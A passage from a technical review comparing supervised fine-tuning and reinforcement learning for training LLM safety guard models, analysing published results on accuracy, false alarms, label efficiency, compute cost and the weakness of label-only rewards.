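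XSTest is not on the list either, yet it shows by far the largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.816. The test is designed to catch oversensitive models, using harmless requests that contain alarming words. Zheng and colleagues report accuracy as well as F1 on its 1,800 replies, and the two figures together show what changed. If E is the number of wrong verdicts, the number of harmful replies the model caught is

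E × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1)).

Without reinforcement learning, RSafe had an accuracy of 76.9%, with 416 wrong verdicts, and caught about 124 harmful replies. The full model had an accuracy of 97.0%, with 54 wrong verdicts, and caught about 120. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't help RSafe catch more harmful replies. Nearly all of the improvement came from about 360 fewer false alarms.

This improvement is valuable because a guard model that blocks hundreds of harmless replies is of little use. But Zheng and colleagues had added OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, to the training data to reduce oversensitivity. Label-only SFT on the same data might also have reduced it. Leaving out XSTest cuts RSafe's average gain over the prompted model from 12 points to 6.

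GuardReasoner-8B is the closest thing to an SFT baseline. It was trained on GPT-4o's reasoning traces and then on preference pairs, and it averages 0.821 on the same six test sets, nearly the same as RSafe's 0.818. But it started from a different base model and had over twelve times as many examples, so the similar scores are better evidence about how many labels each method needs than about which is more accurate. RSafe's result does show that a model can reach competitive accuracy without copying a stronger model's explanations.

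### Label-only SFT against reasoning and reinforcement learning together

Hoover and colleagues did include a label-only baseline. They trained Qwen3-4B in several ways and tested each version on two collections. DynaBench, which they built themselves, has 543 test conversations, each with its own written policy of up to 91 rules. The WildGuard test covers conventional harms. The F1 scores were:

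| Training | Source of training data | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| 40,000 examples, label-only SFT | DynaBench | 53.2 | 75.9 |
| 40,000 examples, SFT with traces, then 11,000 with GRPO | DynaBench | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Same two-stage recipe | Safety datasets | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Same two-stage recipe | Half from each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

On DynaBench, training on labels alone scored within half a point of the full two-stage recipe, a difference of only a handful of conversations. The label-only model rose from 26.7 to 75.9 even though no rule appears in both the training and test policies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that label-only SFT merely memorises categories. The training set also contained 40,000 different policies, so memorising them would not have helped much.

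On WildGuard, by contrast, the two-stage recipe beat label-only SFT by 14.8 points. The DynaBench training data deliberately leaves out the standard safety categories, so the WildGuard score measures how well the model applies what it learned from business rules to ordinary harms.

At least four things could have produced that gap: the traces in the SFT data, GRPO, the additional 11,000 examples, and the reasoning the model writes during the test. Hoover and colleagues tested the last of these by running the finished 8B version of DynaGuard with reasoning on and off. Turning it off lowered F1 from 80.8 to 79.3 on WildGuard and from 73.1 to 72.5 on DynaBench, so reasoning during the test accounted for little of the 8B model's accuracy. However, the model had trained on WildGuard's data, and reasoning may matter more when the content is unfamiliar. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect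 of the traces from that of GRPO. Hoover and colleagues don't report results for an SFT model trained on traces without reinforcement learning, which would have separated the two.

In the last two rows, which use the same recipe, replacing DynaBench data with safety data raised the WildGuard score by 11.6 points and lowered the DynaBench score by 42.1. Adding examples of conventional harms can therefore improve a model's score on those harms almost as much as traces and reinforcement learning combined, which raised it by 14.8 points.

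GuardReasoner-VL (Liu et al.) includes a comparison that DynaGuard lacks. It trained 3B and 7B models on text and images, some on labels alone and others on reasoning traces. At both sizes, the models trained on traces scored higher on prompts and on replies. Part of a two-stage guard model's advantage over a label-only model therefore exists before reinforcement learning begins. The traces came from GPT-4o, so the models trained on them also learned from a much stronger model's analysis of every example.

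### What reinforcement learning adds after reasoning SFT

Four projects scored a model after reasoning SFT and again after reinforcement learning. GuardReasoner-Omni, which covers text, images, video and audio, offers the cleanest comparison. Zhu and colleagues took their reinforcement learning examples from the SFT training set, so the second stage added no new labels. They ran that stage with two rewards, one for correct verdicts only and one that also penalised long answers. The F1 scores are averages over 24 test sets of prompts and eight of replies, weighted by size.

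| | 3B, prompts | 3B, replies | 7B, prompts | 7B, replies | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning SFT | 85.34 | 71.46 | 85.35 | 71.81 | 279 |
| Then GRPO, correct verdicts only | 86.19 | 71.43 | 86.05 | 73.05 | 281 |
| Then GRPO, with length penalty | 86.20 | 72.77 | 86.39 | 72.85 | 177 |

Rewarding correct verdicts alone raised F1 by 0.7 points on average and did not improve the 3B model's score on replies. Adding the length penalty brought the average gain to 1.1 points and made the answers 37% shorter. The shorter answers are the more impressive result of the second stage, because operators pay for every token a guard model writes and SFT had trained the model to write about a hundred more than it needed.

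Zhu and colleagues had already filtered out examples likely to produce unanimous groups, which should have favoured reinforcement learning. Another round of SFT on the remaining examples might also have gained a point, but they didn't try it.

Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard at three sizes, starting from Qwen3Guard-Gen, which is already a guard model but uses a fixed set of categories. They tested it on DynaBench and on AdaptiveSafety, their own set of 1,000 agent records and requests. Accuracy, in per cent, developed as follows:

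| | Original model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, AdaptiveSafety | – | 81.70 | 82.60 |
| 4B, AdaptiveSafety | 59.00 | 89.90 | 89.30 |
| 8B, AdaptiveSafety | 58.90 | 88.40 | 89.50 |
| 0.6B, DynaBench | – | 51.01 | 51.38 |
| 4B, DynaBench | 51.57 | 72.56 | 71.82 |
| 8B, DynaBench | 51.93 | 74.77 | 76.80 |

SFT produced nearly all of the accuracy gain, adding about 30 points on AdaptiveSafety and more than 20 on DynaBench, although the original model's fixed categories put it at a disadvantage. Reinforcement learning then raised the 8B model's accuracy, slightly lowered the 4B model's, and left the 0.6B model at chance on DynaBench. Its average effect across the six rows was +0.5 points.

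Even at 8B, the gains are small in absolute terms, with 11 more correct verdicts out of 1,000 on AdaptiveSafety and also 11 more out of 543 on DynaBench. Whether chance could explain a gain of 11 depends on how many verdicts changed between correct and incorrect, in either direction. If the SFT and final models differed in correctness on 60 conversations, and each difference was equally likely to favour either model, the net gap would have a standard deviation of √60, or about 8, so a gap of 11 would be unremarkable. The same gap would be more convincing if only 20 or 30 verdicts had changed. Feng and colleagues report single runs and don't claim statistical significance.

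They also acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison, because the SFT scores came from an older version of their evaluation program, which calculated the permitted input length differently. Evaluation settings can affect scores more than the training method does. Hoover and colleagues report an F1 of 73.1 for DynaGuard-8B on DynaBench, while Feng and colleagues report 77.3 for the same model on the same 543 conversations. Hoover and colleagues generally sampled answers at random and averaged several runs, whereas Feng and colleagues always took the most probable next token. This four-point difference is twice the largest accuracy gain AdaGuard got from reinforcement learning.

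AdaGuard's reward is based on the whole list of broken rules, and it seems to have worked as intended. The share of conversations in which the model named exactly the right set of rules rose in five of the six comparisons, by an average of 1.1 points. On DynaBench, the 8B model improved from 67.40% to 70.72%, or 18 more conversations. The 4B model also improved slightly on DynaBench by this measure, even though its plain accuracy fell. The second stage is therefore more useful to an operator who needs to know which rule an agent broke than to one who only needs to know that it broke a rule.

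BLM-Guard reports the largest gains from reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues give results for each stage, all using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Strict accuracy requires the model to identify both the general kind of violation, such as false marketing, and the specific one, such as exaggerated income claims.

| Training | Strict accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 64.8% | 73.2 |
| SFT on 5,000 examples with reasoning | 76.8% | 80.9 |
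| SFT on 13,000 examples with reasoning | 79.3% | 86.7 |
| Rule-guided SFT on 5,000 examples | 78.3% | 86.7 |
| Then RL with a reward for matching labels | 80.1% | 89.4 |
| Then RL with a model-scored reward added | 91.4% | 96.9 |

In rule-guided SFT, the loss has one term for the right answer and another that pushes the reasoning towards keywords from the correct violation. Reinforcement learning with a label-matching reward then raised F1 by 2.7 points and strict accuracy by 1.8 points. By comparison, increasing the number of examples in ordinary reasoning SFT from 5,000 to 13,000 raised F1 by 5.8 points.

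The 7.5-point F1 gain in the last row, from Yang and colleagues, came with an added reward from another model. That model reads the trace, the correct labels and the platform's guidelines, writes its own scoring criteria and grades the answer against them. The guard model therefore gets far more information per example than whether its label was right. The result suggests that a better reward can matter more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning, but it provides little evidence about the label-matching rewards that most guard projects use.

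Two features of the design make even the 2.7 points uncertain. First, the reinforcement learning stage changed the data as well as the training method. Yang and colleagues selected examples that their model got wrong in all four attempts, and joined related pieces of text and risky speech transcripts to make harder cases. Second, the model in the first row isn't quite a label-only classifier. It apparently still wrote some reasoning during the test, since Yang and colleagues give it a score for reasoning quality.

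GuardReasoner-VL's second stage has the same problem. Liu and colleagues used 12,000 examples for it, a fifth of which they made by joining pairs of harder ones. F1 fell when they separately removed the joined examples, the gradual tightening of the limit on updates, and the reward's length term. The joined examples are a change to the data that a developer could also make in SFT.

The length term gives the models an incentive to write more, and the 7B model's traces grew longer during training. When Liu and colleagues capped that incentive at a sixth of the maximum length, the 7B model's average output fell from 208 tokens to 180 and its F1 from 78.3 to 77.2. The 3B model lost only 0.4 points. Longer reasoning can therefore add about a point of accuracy, but length alone doesn't explain the improvement from reinforcement learning, which also raised GuardReasoner-Omni's accuracy by a point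 while shortening its reasoning.

### Whether to run SFT first

ProGuard addresses a narrower choice. Developers who have already decided on reinforcement learning still have to decide what to start from. Yu and colleagues compared three starting points, all based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and gave each the same reinforcement learning on their moderation data:

| Starting point | Average length of reasoning |
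|---|---|
| The original model | 52 tokens |
| VLAA-Thinker, a version already trained to reason | 66 tokens |
| The original model after SFT on 2,000 GPT-4o traces | 114 tokens |

Yu and colleagues tested the three models on five tasks, which ranged from labelling content as safe or unsafe to naming a type of harm missing from the supplied policy. Each model did better on some tasks and worse on others, and the researchers declined to name an overall best. They chose the original model because it reached similar results with less than half as much reasoning as the model that began with SFT.

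This is evidence that a guard model can learn from rewards without SFT first. Chu and colleagues' base model did need SFT, but Yu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues each started from a model that already followed instructions. Such a model can fairly easily learn to put its reasoning and verdict in the right places.

However, the experiment is a weak test of full-scale SFT because it used only 2,000 traces, compared with 123,000 for GuardReasoner-VL. A set that small can teach a format and a style, but probably not much about moderation. ProGuard also doesn't include a model trained by SFT alone, so it can't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

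A comparison of the finished ProGuard and GuardReasoner-VL partly fills the gap, because both 7B models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Yu and colleagues' tests on text, ProGuard, trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored 0.2 points higher than the two-stage GuardReasoner-VL on prompts and 1.3 lower on replies, so the two methods came out about even. ProGuard led by 8 points on prompts that combined text and images and by 17 on replies to them, but those tests came from BeaverTails-V, one of ProGuard's training sources.

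These scores are only comparable within one set of tests, so gains calculated by subtracting one paper's score from another's are of little use in this field. GuardReasoner-VL-7B scores 95.3 on ToxicChat in Yu and colleagues' results but 76.5 in its developers' own. The gap is so large that the two teams must have calculated F1 differently or used different versions of the test.

ProGuard skips SFT and has the advantage of shorter reasoning, but starting with SFT doesn't rule that out. GuardReasoner-Omni began with SFT on long traces, and a length penalty then shortened its reasoning by more than a third without lowering F1. A developer who has other reasons to start with written traces can shorten the reasoning later.

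### The size of the gain

Label-matching reinforcement learning adds an estimated gain of about one point of F1 to a model that has already had reasoning SFT, with three points as a generous upper figure. GuardReasoner-Omni deserves the most weight because its second stage used no new labels and its averages cover 32 test sets. The upper figure comes from BLM-Guard. AdaGuard's results are in accuracy rather than F1, and they fit the same range but include losses.

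Even one point may overstate the gain from reinforcement learning. All of these projects gave the final model more training than its SFT checkpoint, and none tested the effect of more SFT instead. Developers also tend to publish the training methods that worked. But the gain could be larger for a model whose SFT was short or poor, since it would have more mistakes left to correct.

Disputable labels also limit how much any method can gain. Annotators of the Aegis dataset agreed with each other 74% of the time. The WildGuard test labels a request for Clark Kent's home address as a harmful attempt to obtain private information, so a guard model is marked wrong if it judges the request harmless because Superman is fictional. Once SFT has corrected the clear mistakes, disagreements of this kind will make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Reinforcement learning can raise the score on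 those only by teaching the model to agree with questionable labels.

RSafe and DynaGuard report much larger gains. RSafe's 12 points are the difference between a trained model and a prompted one, and DynaGuard's 14.8 points on WildGuard come from a combination of traces, reinforcement learning and additional examples. Neither result is a reason to expect a double-figure improvement from replacing SFT with reinforcement learning.

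The direct camp predicted that reinforcement learning would add little once SFT had used the labels well, and so far this has held up fairly well, at least for ordinary accuracy. A one-point gain in F1 is still useful to an operator with heavy traffic. The guard model that caught 80 of 100 harmful messages and wrongly flagged 40 of 900 harmless ones made 60 mistakes. If its F1 rose by one point and it still caught 80, it would make 57.

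## How many labelled examples each method needs

Reinforcement learning adds only about a point of F1 to a guard model already trained on thousands of written traces. The case for it is stronger when labels are scarce, as they usually are when a platform writes a new policy. Liu and colleagues at Meta report that reinforcement learning can match supervised fine-tuning while using a tenth of the labels, and perhaps a hundredth.

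### Meta's comparison

The study covers three tasks from Meta's production systems, called Task 1, Task 2 and Task 3. In each task, a model decides whether content violates a policy. In the sample prompt, the model receives a post, the account's name, biography, country and follower count, and some of the account's recent posts. It works through the policy step by step, then gives an answer for each step and a final verdict.

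Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads text and images, in three ways. They ran SFT alone on increasingly large datasets, up to tens of thousands of examples. They ran reinforcement learning alone on 661 examples for Task 1 and 200 for Task 3. They also ran reinforcement learning starting from SFT models trained on different amounts of data.

A model trained with reinforcement learning alone often matched or beat one trained with SFT on tens of thousands of examples. Reinforcement learning after SFT on thousands of examples typically raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 points. The gain was smaller after SFT on tens of thousands of examples.

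The gain of 5 to 15 points is hard to compare with the one-point gain in F1 in other projects, because recall at a strict threshold can jump when a few harmless posts stop getting very high scores, even if F1 barely moves. Meta's second stage also used new, high-quality labels, whereas GuardReasoner-Omni's reused its SFT data.

The gain may shrink because a model that has seen tens of thousands of examples has fewer mistakes left to correct. Heavy SFT may also have made the model's rollouts too similar, as Liu and colleagues argue. Experiments in *ToolSafe* (2026) on a guard model for AI agents' tool use support this second explanation. SFT reduced the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's output, a measure of its variety, from 0.74 to 0.61. Reinforcement learning alone generalised better to varied agent records than SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

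Skipping SFT doesn't always work, though. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), a study of hateful and propagandistic memes, GRPO made only modest gains when it started from the pretrained model. It did better after SFT on labels and explanations, probably because the model no longer had to learn the output format and the policy at the same time.

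### Choosing examples by disagreement

Liu and colleagues then tried to get by with even fewer labels, using a method they call disagreement filtering. They gave each of 677 Task 1 examples to Qwen3-8B six times, twice at each of three sampling temperatures. If all six verdicts were right, they called the example easy, and if all six were wrong, hard. The rest were disagreement examples. They then trained the model with GRPO on different subsets:

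| Training examples | Reported number | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The 61 disagreement examples worked as well as the full set, which is unsurprising because easy examples mostly produce unanimous groups. The finding that easy examples add little to training is stronger than Liu and colleagues' other conclusion, that removing hard examples consistently improves performance. When they removed only the hard examples, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86.

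The reported subset sizes don't add up. The 76 hard examples, 61 disagreements and 566 easy examples sum to 703, but the reported total is 677. The disagreements and easy examples sum to 627, but their reported total is 601. Both sums are 26 too high, so a single wrong count could explain both discrepancies. There may have been 540 easy examples rather than 566, or 35 disagreements rather than 61.

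Finding disagreements doesn't require labels, because the program only compares the model's verdicts. An operator could therefore run the model on unlabelled posts and send only the disputed ones to expert reviewers. At the rate in Meta's data, about one post in eleven would go to reviewers. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, since they already had labels for all 677 examples.

The hundredfold figure is an extrapolation that multiplies the savings from two different experiments. In the first, a direct comparison, reinforcement learning needed roughly a tenth as many labels as SFT. In the second, filtering reduced the number of labels by a factor of eleven, but there was no SFT model for comparison. The first experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured recall at 90% precision, while the second used Qwen3-8B and measured F1. Scores also vary between experiments for unexplained reasons. Qwen3-8B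 reached an F1 of at most 0.61 on Task 1 in a test of different rewards, compared with 0.87 in the filtering experiment.

### Whether the labels were equally good

The tenfold saving is uncertain because Liu and colleagues may have compared good labels with worse ones. They chose high-quality examples for reinforcement learning and sampled them in the same way as the gold-standard set, but they don't say where the SFT labels came from. Meta's expert reviewers label roughly 300 examples a week and would need more than a year to label 20,000, so most of the SFT labels probably came from a cheaper source.

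In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) fine-tuned two small Gemini models at Google to detect ads that break the company's policies. The team trained the baseline models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. For the other models, they grouped similar ads and looked for near-identical pairs that a language model had labelled differently. Experts labelled those pairs, and the team retrained the model and repeated the process five or six times.

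They measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Model and task | About 100,000 crowdsourced labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

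Training on the experts' labels worked at least as well as training on the crowdsourced ones, with 220 to 400 times fewer examples. Krause and Chang don't mention reinforcement learning. The 10,000-fold figure in their title refers to larger production models. The crowdsourced labels were poor, with a kappa against the experts of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The team also raised the share of violations in the examples from about 5% to about 40%, so the gain may come as much from selection and balance as from label accuracy. Any of these differences could also explain part of Meta's result.

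The comparison still needs a test of SFT on the same 661 examples that Meta used for reinforcement learning. If SFT scored far lower, the training method would explain why fewer examples were needed, whereas a similar score would mean the labels explain it.

A count of labels may also leave out some human input. Meta's standard reward gives equal weight to the verdict, the format, the length and a judge's assessment of the reasoning against a written rubric. For Task 3, people supplied the rubric annotations. Liu and colleagues don't specify which reward they used in the data comparison, but if it was this one, each of the 200 Task 3 examples may have included several human judgments.

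### Why a few hundred labels can be enough

A small number of labels could plausibly improve a safety judgment model a lot if the base model learned most of what it needs in pretraining. Text from the internet includes many examples of scams, threats and impersonation. A model trained on it may already give the right verdict on a post in six attempts out of ten, in which case training on a label mainly teaches it which of its existing answers to prefer.

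Liu and colleagues looked for this effect on Task 2. They sampled up to 32 rollouts per post, from an SFT model and from the same model after reinforcement learning, and counted the posts on which at least half the rollouts were correct:

| Rollouts per post | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Reinforcement learning raised single-rollout accuracy by ten points. Taking a majority vote over 32 rollouts raised the SFT model's accuracy by five points without further training. The SFT model could therefore have achieved about half of the ten-point gain by giving its most common answer more consistently. The other half required changing its most common answer on some posts, which voting can't do. After reinforcement learning, the model answered so consistently that voting over 32 rollouts was hardly more accurate than using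 one.

They also measured how often at least one rollout was correct, and treated the gap between that figure and single-rollout accuracy as a loose upper limit on what reinforcement learning can add. The limit is very loose for a two-label task, because a model guessing at random would be right at least once in five attempts 97% of the time.

The same measure is more informative when answers are hard to guess. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on arithmetic problems with whole-number answers. The untrained model solved 98% of 100 sampled problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the models trained with GRPO solved about 96%, so GRPO didn't extend the range of problems the model could solve. It did raise the success rate of a single random attempt from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%.

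### SFT on a small number of written traces

A developer can also get by with fewer labels by adding a written trace to each. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested this at NVIDIA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote the traces with the correct labels in front of it. The researchers filtered out traces that were repetitive or mentioned the given labels, then trained on subsets of different sizes. They averaged F1 over a range of public tests:

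| Training data | Passes through the data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.774 |
| 500 traces | 5 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 traces | 5 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 traces | 5 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 traces | 5 | 0.840 |
| 500 traces | 50 | 0.828 |
| Full dataset, with traces | 5 | 0.841 |
| Full dataset, labels only | 5 | 0.832 |

The scores for 500 to 5,000 traces with five passes are averages over four random subsets. Performance levelled off at 5,000 examples, where reasoning SFT did slightly better than label-only SFT trained on the whole dataset.

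With 500 labelled traces, the model did worse than the original Llama after five passes but reached 0.828 after fifty. Fifty passes through 500 traces take as many training steps as five passes through 5,000, which gave 0.840. This suggests that most of the larger set's advantage in the table came from longer training, and only about 0.01 from having ten times as many labels. However, the fifty-pass score comes from a single subset.

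SFT can also work with a few hundred labels if a stronger model explains them, which further weakens Meta's comparison. When Sreedhar and colleagues tested on custom policies, a model trained on 500 examples with explanations even outperformed one trained on the full dataset with labels only, with an F1 of 0.864 against 0.845. However, they don't report results for label-only SFT on the small subsets. It might also have levelled off early, in which case the explanations would account for less of the 500-example model's performance.

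For familiar kinds of harm, the traces also needn't be long. When DeepSeek-R1 shortened them from about 300 tokens to a single sentence of about 15, F1 on the standard safety tests stayed at 0.841, although the model trained on the shorter traces did worse on custom policies.

Teacher-written traces waste some labels, often in the cases where a label would be most informative. *MobileGrail* (2026), a project on guard models for agents that operate phones, dropped examples from SFT if the teacher's verdict contradicted the human label, but could keep them for reinforcement learning, which needs only the label. Even after setting some records aside for validation, it had 614 more steps in its reinforcement learning set than in its SFT set.

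Sreedhar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with GRPO. They varied the learning rate, sampling temperature, KL penalty and number of rollouts, but every GRPO model did worse than its SFT counterpart. In their best attempt, they took an SFT model trained on 5,000 examples and trained it further on difficult examples, which an SFT model had judged correctly in two or three attempts out of four, and average F1 fell by 1.1%.

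Giving a model more SFT, with extra copies of the difficult examples, raised F1 by about half a point. This is the closest any guard project has come to testing whether more SFT could replace the reinforcement learning stage, and the extra SFT did better than reinforcement learning. However, the SFT and reinforcement learning runs started from different models, and the SFT run also repeated the full dataset.

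### Reinforcement learning on small datasets in other fields

Studies of artificial reasoning problems have compared reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on the same few hundred labels, but moderation studies have not. The reasoning studies provide stronger evidence for reinforcement learning than the moderation studies do.

Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 100, 200 or 500 problems. Some sets contained only easy problems, and others mixed easy, medium and hard ones. These are the test accuracies, in per cent, for counting and spatial problems:

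| Training problems | Counting, easy only | Counting, mixed | Spatial, easy only | Spatial, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 100 | 21.9 | 44.2 | 49.9 | 56.6 |
| 200 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 56.7 | 54.3 |
| 500 | 44.2 | 35.5 | 53.1 | 55.7 |

On the counting task, training on 100 mixed problems worked as well as training on 500 easy ones, while training on 100 easy problems made the model worse than it was before training. Like Meta's filtering results, this suggests that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. More data sometimes made results worse because the number of training steps was fixed, so the model saw each problem less often. On a third task, about graphs, no training set raised accuracy by more than about seven points, largely because many answers were cut off by the length limit. Each figure comes from one training run.

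Chaudhry used the same type of counting problem to compare GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In that method, the model writes many answers to each problem, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model then learns from them by SFT. Both methods used the same problems, the same answer checker and, on the first two sets, the same number of sampled answers. Chaudhry tried nine SFT configurations for each set but used one standard recipe for GRPO. Without training, the model solved 67.3% of the test problems:

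| Training set | Rejection-sampling SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy problems | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 mixed problems | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 73 problems the model sometimes solves | 66.9% | 77.8% |

Here reinforcement learning gained much more than SFT from the same labels, partly because GRPO keeps sampling from the model as it improves. When Chaudhry repeated the SFT method in three rounds, with new answers from the current model in the last two, this closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between the methods on the last set. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, which rejection sampling discards.

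This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning itself can reduce the need for labels, but two differences limit what we can conclude about guard models. The SFT model learned from its own answers rather than a stronger model's, so the experiment doesn't test the approach that worked for Sreedhar and colleagues. The correct answers were also whole numbers, which are much harder to reach by faulty reasoning than one of two verdicts, so the model learns more from each label.

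Success with few examples also depends heavily on the base model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training on a single mathematics problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score by 17.8 points, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained less and its training was unstable. Rahman, Shen and colleagues found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) that Qwen models did nearly as well with eight mathematics or science problems as with 2,048, whereas Llama models needed at least 512 to make meaningful progress.

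When trained on eight problems, the Llama model got nearly every training answer right within 100 steps but improved much less than Qwen on new problems. Many of its correct answers came after reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests it had memorised them. Memorising should be even easier when each answer is only "safe" or "unsafe".

Rahman and colleagues fixed the problem by running SFT first, on 43,500 mathematics prompts with full reasoning traces. SFT on the same prompts with only the final solutions didn't work. The later stage needed only eight labels because SFT had already used tens of thousands of worked examples. Extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gains further. In moderation, a base model's familiarity with harmful content might help in the same way, but it would help less with a platform's own exceptions and definitions.

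They also tested wrong labels by replacing correct answers with the model's most common mistake. Replacing up to 30% did little harm, and Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science. A guard model could not tolerate that many, because its only possible mistake is the opposite verdict. With half the labels wrong it would have nothing to learn from, and with 70% wrong it would learn to reverse the policy.

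### Labels saved and computing time spent

Reinforcement learning partly replaces labels with computation, since the model writes many rollouts for each label. On Task 1, Liu and colleagues report a score of 0.17 with eight rollouts per post, 0.31 with 32 and 0.65 with 64. Recall at 90% precision rose from 0.18 to 0.81 when they increased the effective batch size (the amount of data behind each update) from 128 to 1,024. A developer who had Meta's 661 labels but not its computing budget might get very little from them. Too few rollouts may be one reason GRPO failed at NVIDIA, where Sreedhar and colleagues used between four and 16.

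Meta's results improved sharply when training reached 2.4 billion tokens and levelled off from 4.8 billion. On Task 2, the team's faster software processed 4,600 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, 2.4 billion tokens take about 145 GPU-hours. By comparison, one SFT pass through 20,000 examples would process 60 million tokens if each had 3,000 tokens, a fortieth as many.

The compute gap between SFT and GRPO was smaller at NVIDIA. SFT runs took 1 to 4 hours on 8 A100 GPUs (8 to 32 GPU-hours), while GRPO runs took 4 to 8 hours on 8 or 16 A100s (32 to 128 GPU-hours). Bauer and colleagues used 20 to 48 GPU-hours to train a smaller model on up to 500 problems.

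For most companies this is a good trade. If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, 145 GPU-hours cost $435, far less than several months of expert labelling. The larger expense comes after training, because a model trained to reason normally has to reason about every post it judges. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has accounted for as much as 16% of total computation in some of its recent launches.

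### When labels are plentiful

gpt-oss-safeguard takes the saving of labels furthest, since an operator only has to write a policy. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many labels it used to train the model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for a test in which the model applies several policies at once and has to get all of them right. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it came from. On two public tests, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, it gained about 2.5 points of F1.

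OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, the content is too nuanced for a small classifier, there are too few examples to train one, or a good explanation matters more than speed. But it says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can do better, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It gives no scores for those classifiers, so the size of their advantage is unknown.

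This could be consistent with Meta's finding that a few hundred labels can match tens of thousands. gpt-oss-safeguard had no labelled examples for the operator's own policy, while Meta trained its models on examples of the exact task they would perform. OpenAI also specifies that the classifiers' labels were high quality, which Meta doesn't say of its SFT data. A few hundred expert labels could be about as useful as tens of thousands of ordinary ones, but less useful than tens of thousands of good ones.

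Some developers have so many labels that they have little need for a method that uses fewer. *YuFeng-XGuard*, for example, compared SFT with SFT followed by GRPO on two million examples. A team with a new policy and a few hundred expert labels has more reason to try reinforcement learning, but it should also try longer SFT on the same examples with written traces. As labels accumulate, the team can again consider a small classifier, which can work alongside the reasoning moderator. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses fast classifiers to find relevant content and its reasoning model to review what they select.

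## Failures that come from rewarding only the final label

Reinforcement learning can work with few labels because a program uses each label to compute a reward for every rollout. Developers call these rewards verifiable, a term from mathematics and programming, where a program can confirm that an answer equals 24 or that code passes its tests. In moderation, the program can confirm only that the model's label matches an annotator's.

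The annotator who assigned the final label may have made a mistake or applied a different policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system in which language models debate whether a text breaks a written policy, and it lists labels in public test sets that differ from the system's verdicts. In one case, a chatbot explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw egg. The dataset labels the reply safe, but the policy CourtGuard applied forbids false information presented as fact. The label could be a mistake, or it could follow a narrower policy that doesn't cover bad medical advice. Either way, a guard model trained to match the label would lose reward whenever it flagged the reply.

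Nor does anything check the trace, so one that misreads the policy can still earn full reward.

### Rewards for lucky guesses

With only two verdicts, this happens often. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models the chance that faulty reasoning reaches the right answer as a mixture of guessing and habit:

P = λ/n + (1 − λ)s.

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight on random guessing, and s is the chance that the model's habits favour the right option. A guard model has two options, so n = 2 and random guessing is right half the time. Suppose the model guesses in half of the cases (λ = 0.5) and otherwise flags any mention of weapons, which is right 80% of the time (s = 0.8). Then P, the chance of a correct label, is 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65.

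Suppose a model argues soundly in 40 of 100 rollouts and is right in 95% of those. In the other 60 it guesses and is right half the time. It receives 38 rewards for sound arguments and 30 for guesses, so 44% of its rewards go to guesses. If the task instead had whole-number answers that a guess hit 1% of the time, under 2% of the rewards would go to guesses.

In a large group, sound arguments still have a higher mean advantage (+0.58) than guesses (−0.39). But each lucky guess gets +0.69, the same as a correct verdict with a sound argument, so GRPO has to average over many rollouts before the difference appears.

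If a model guesses each verdict by coin flip, all eight verdicts in a group agree only 0.8% of the time, so almost every group produces an update, usually a strong one. These updates push the verdict towards the label, as label-only SFT would, but they push the trace in random directions because no trace leads to the right verdict more often than any other.

### Reasoning that shrinks during training

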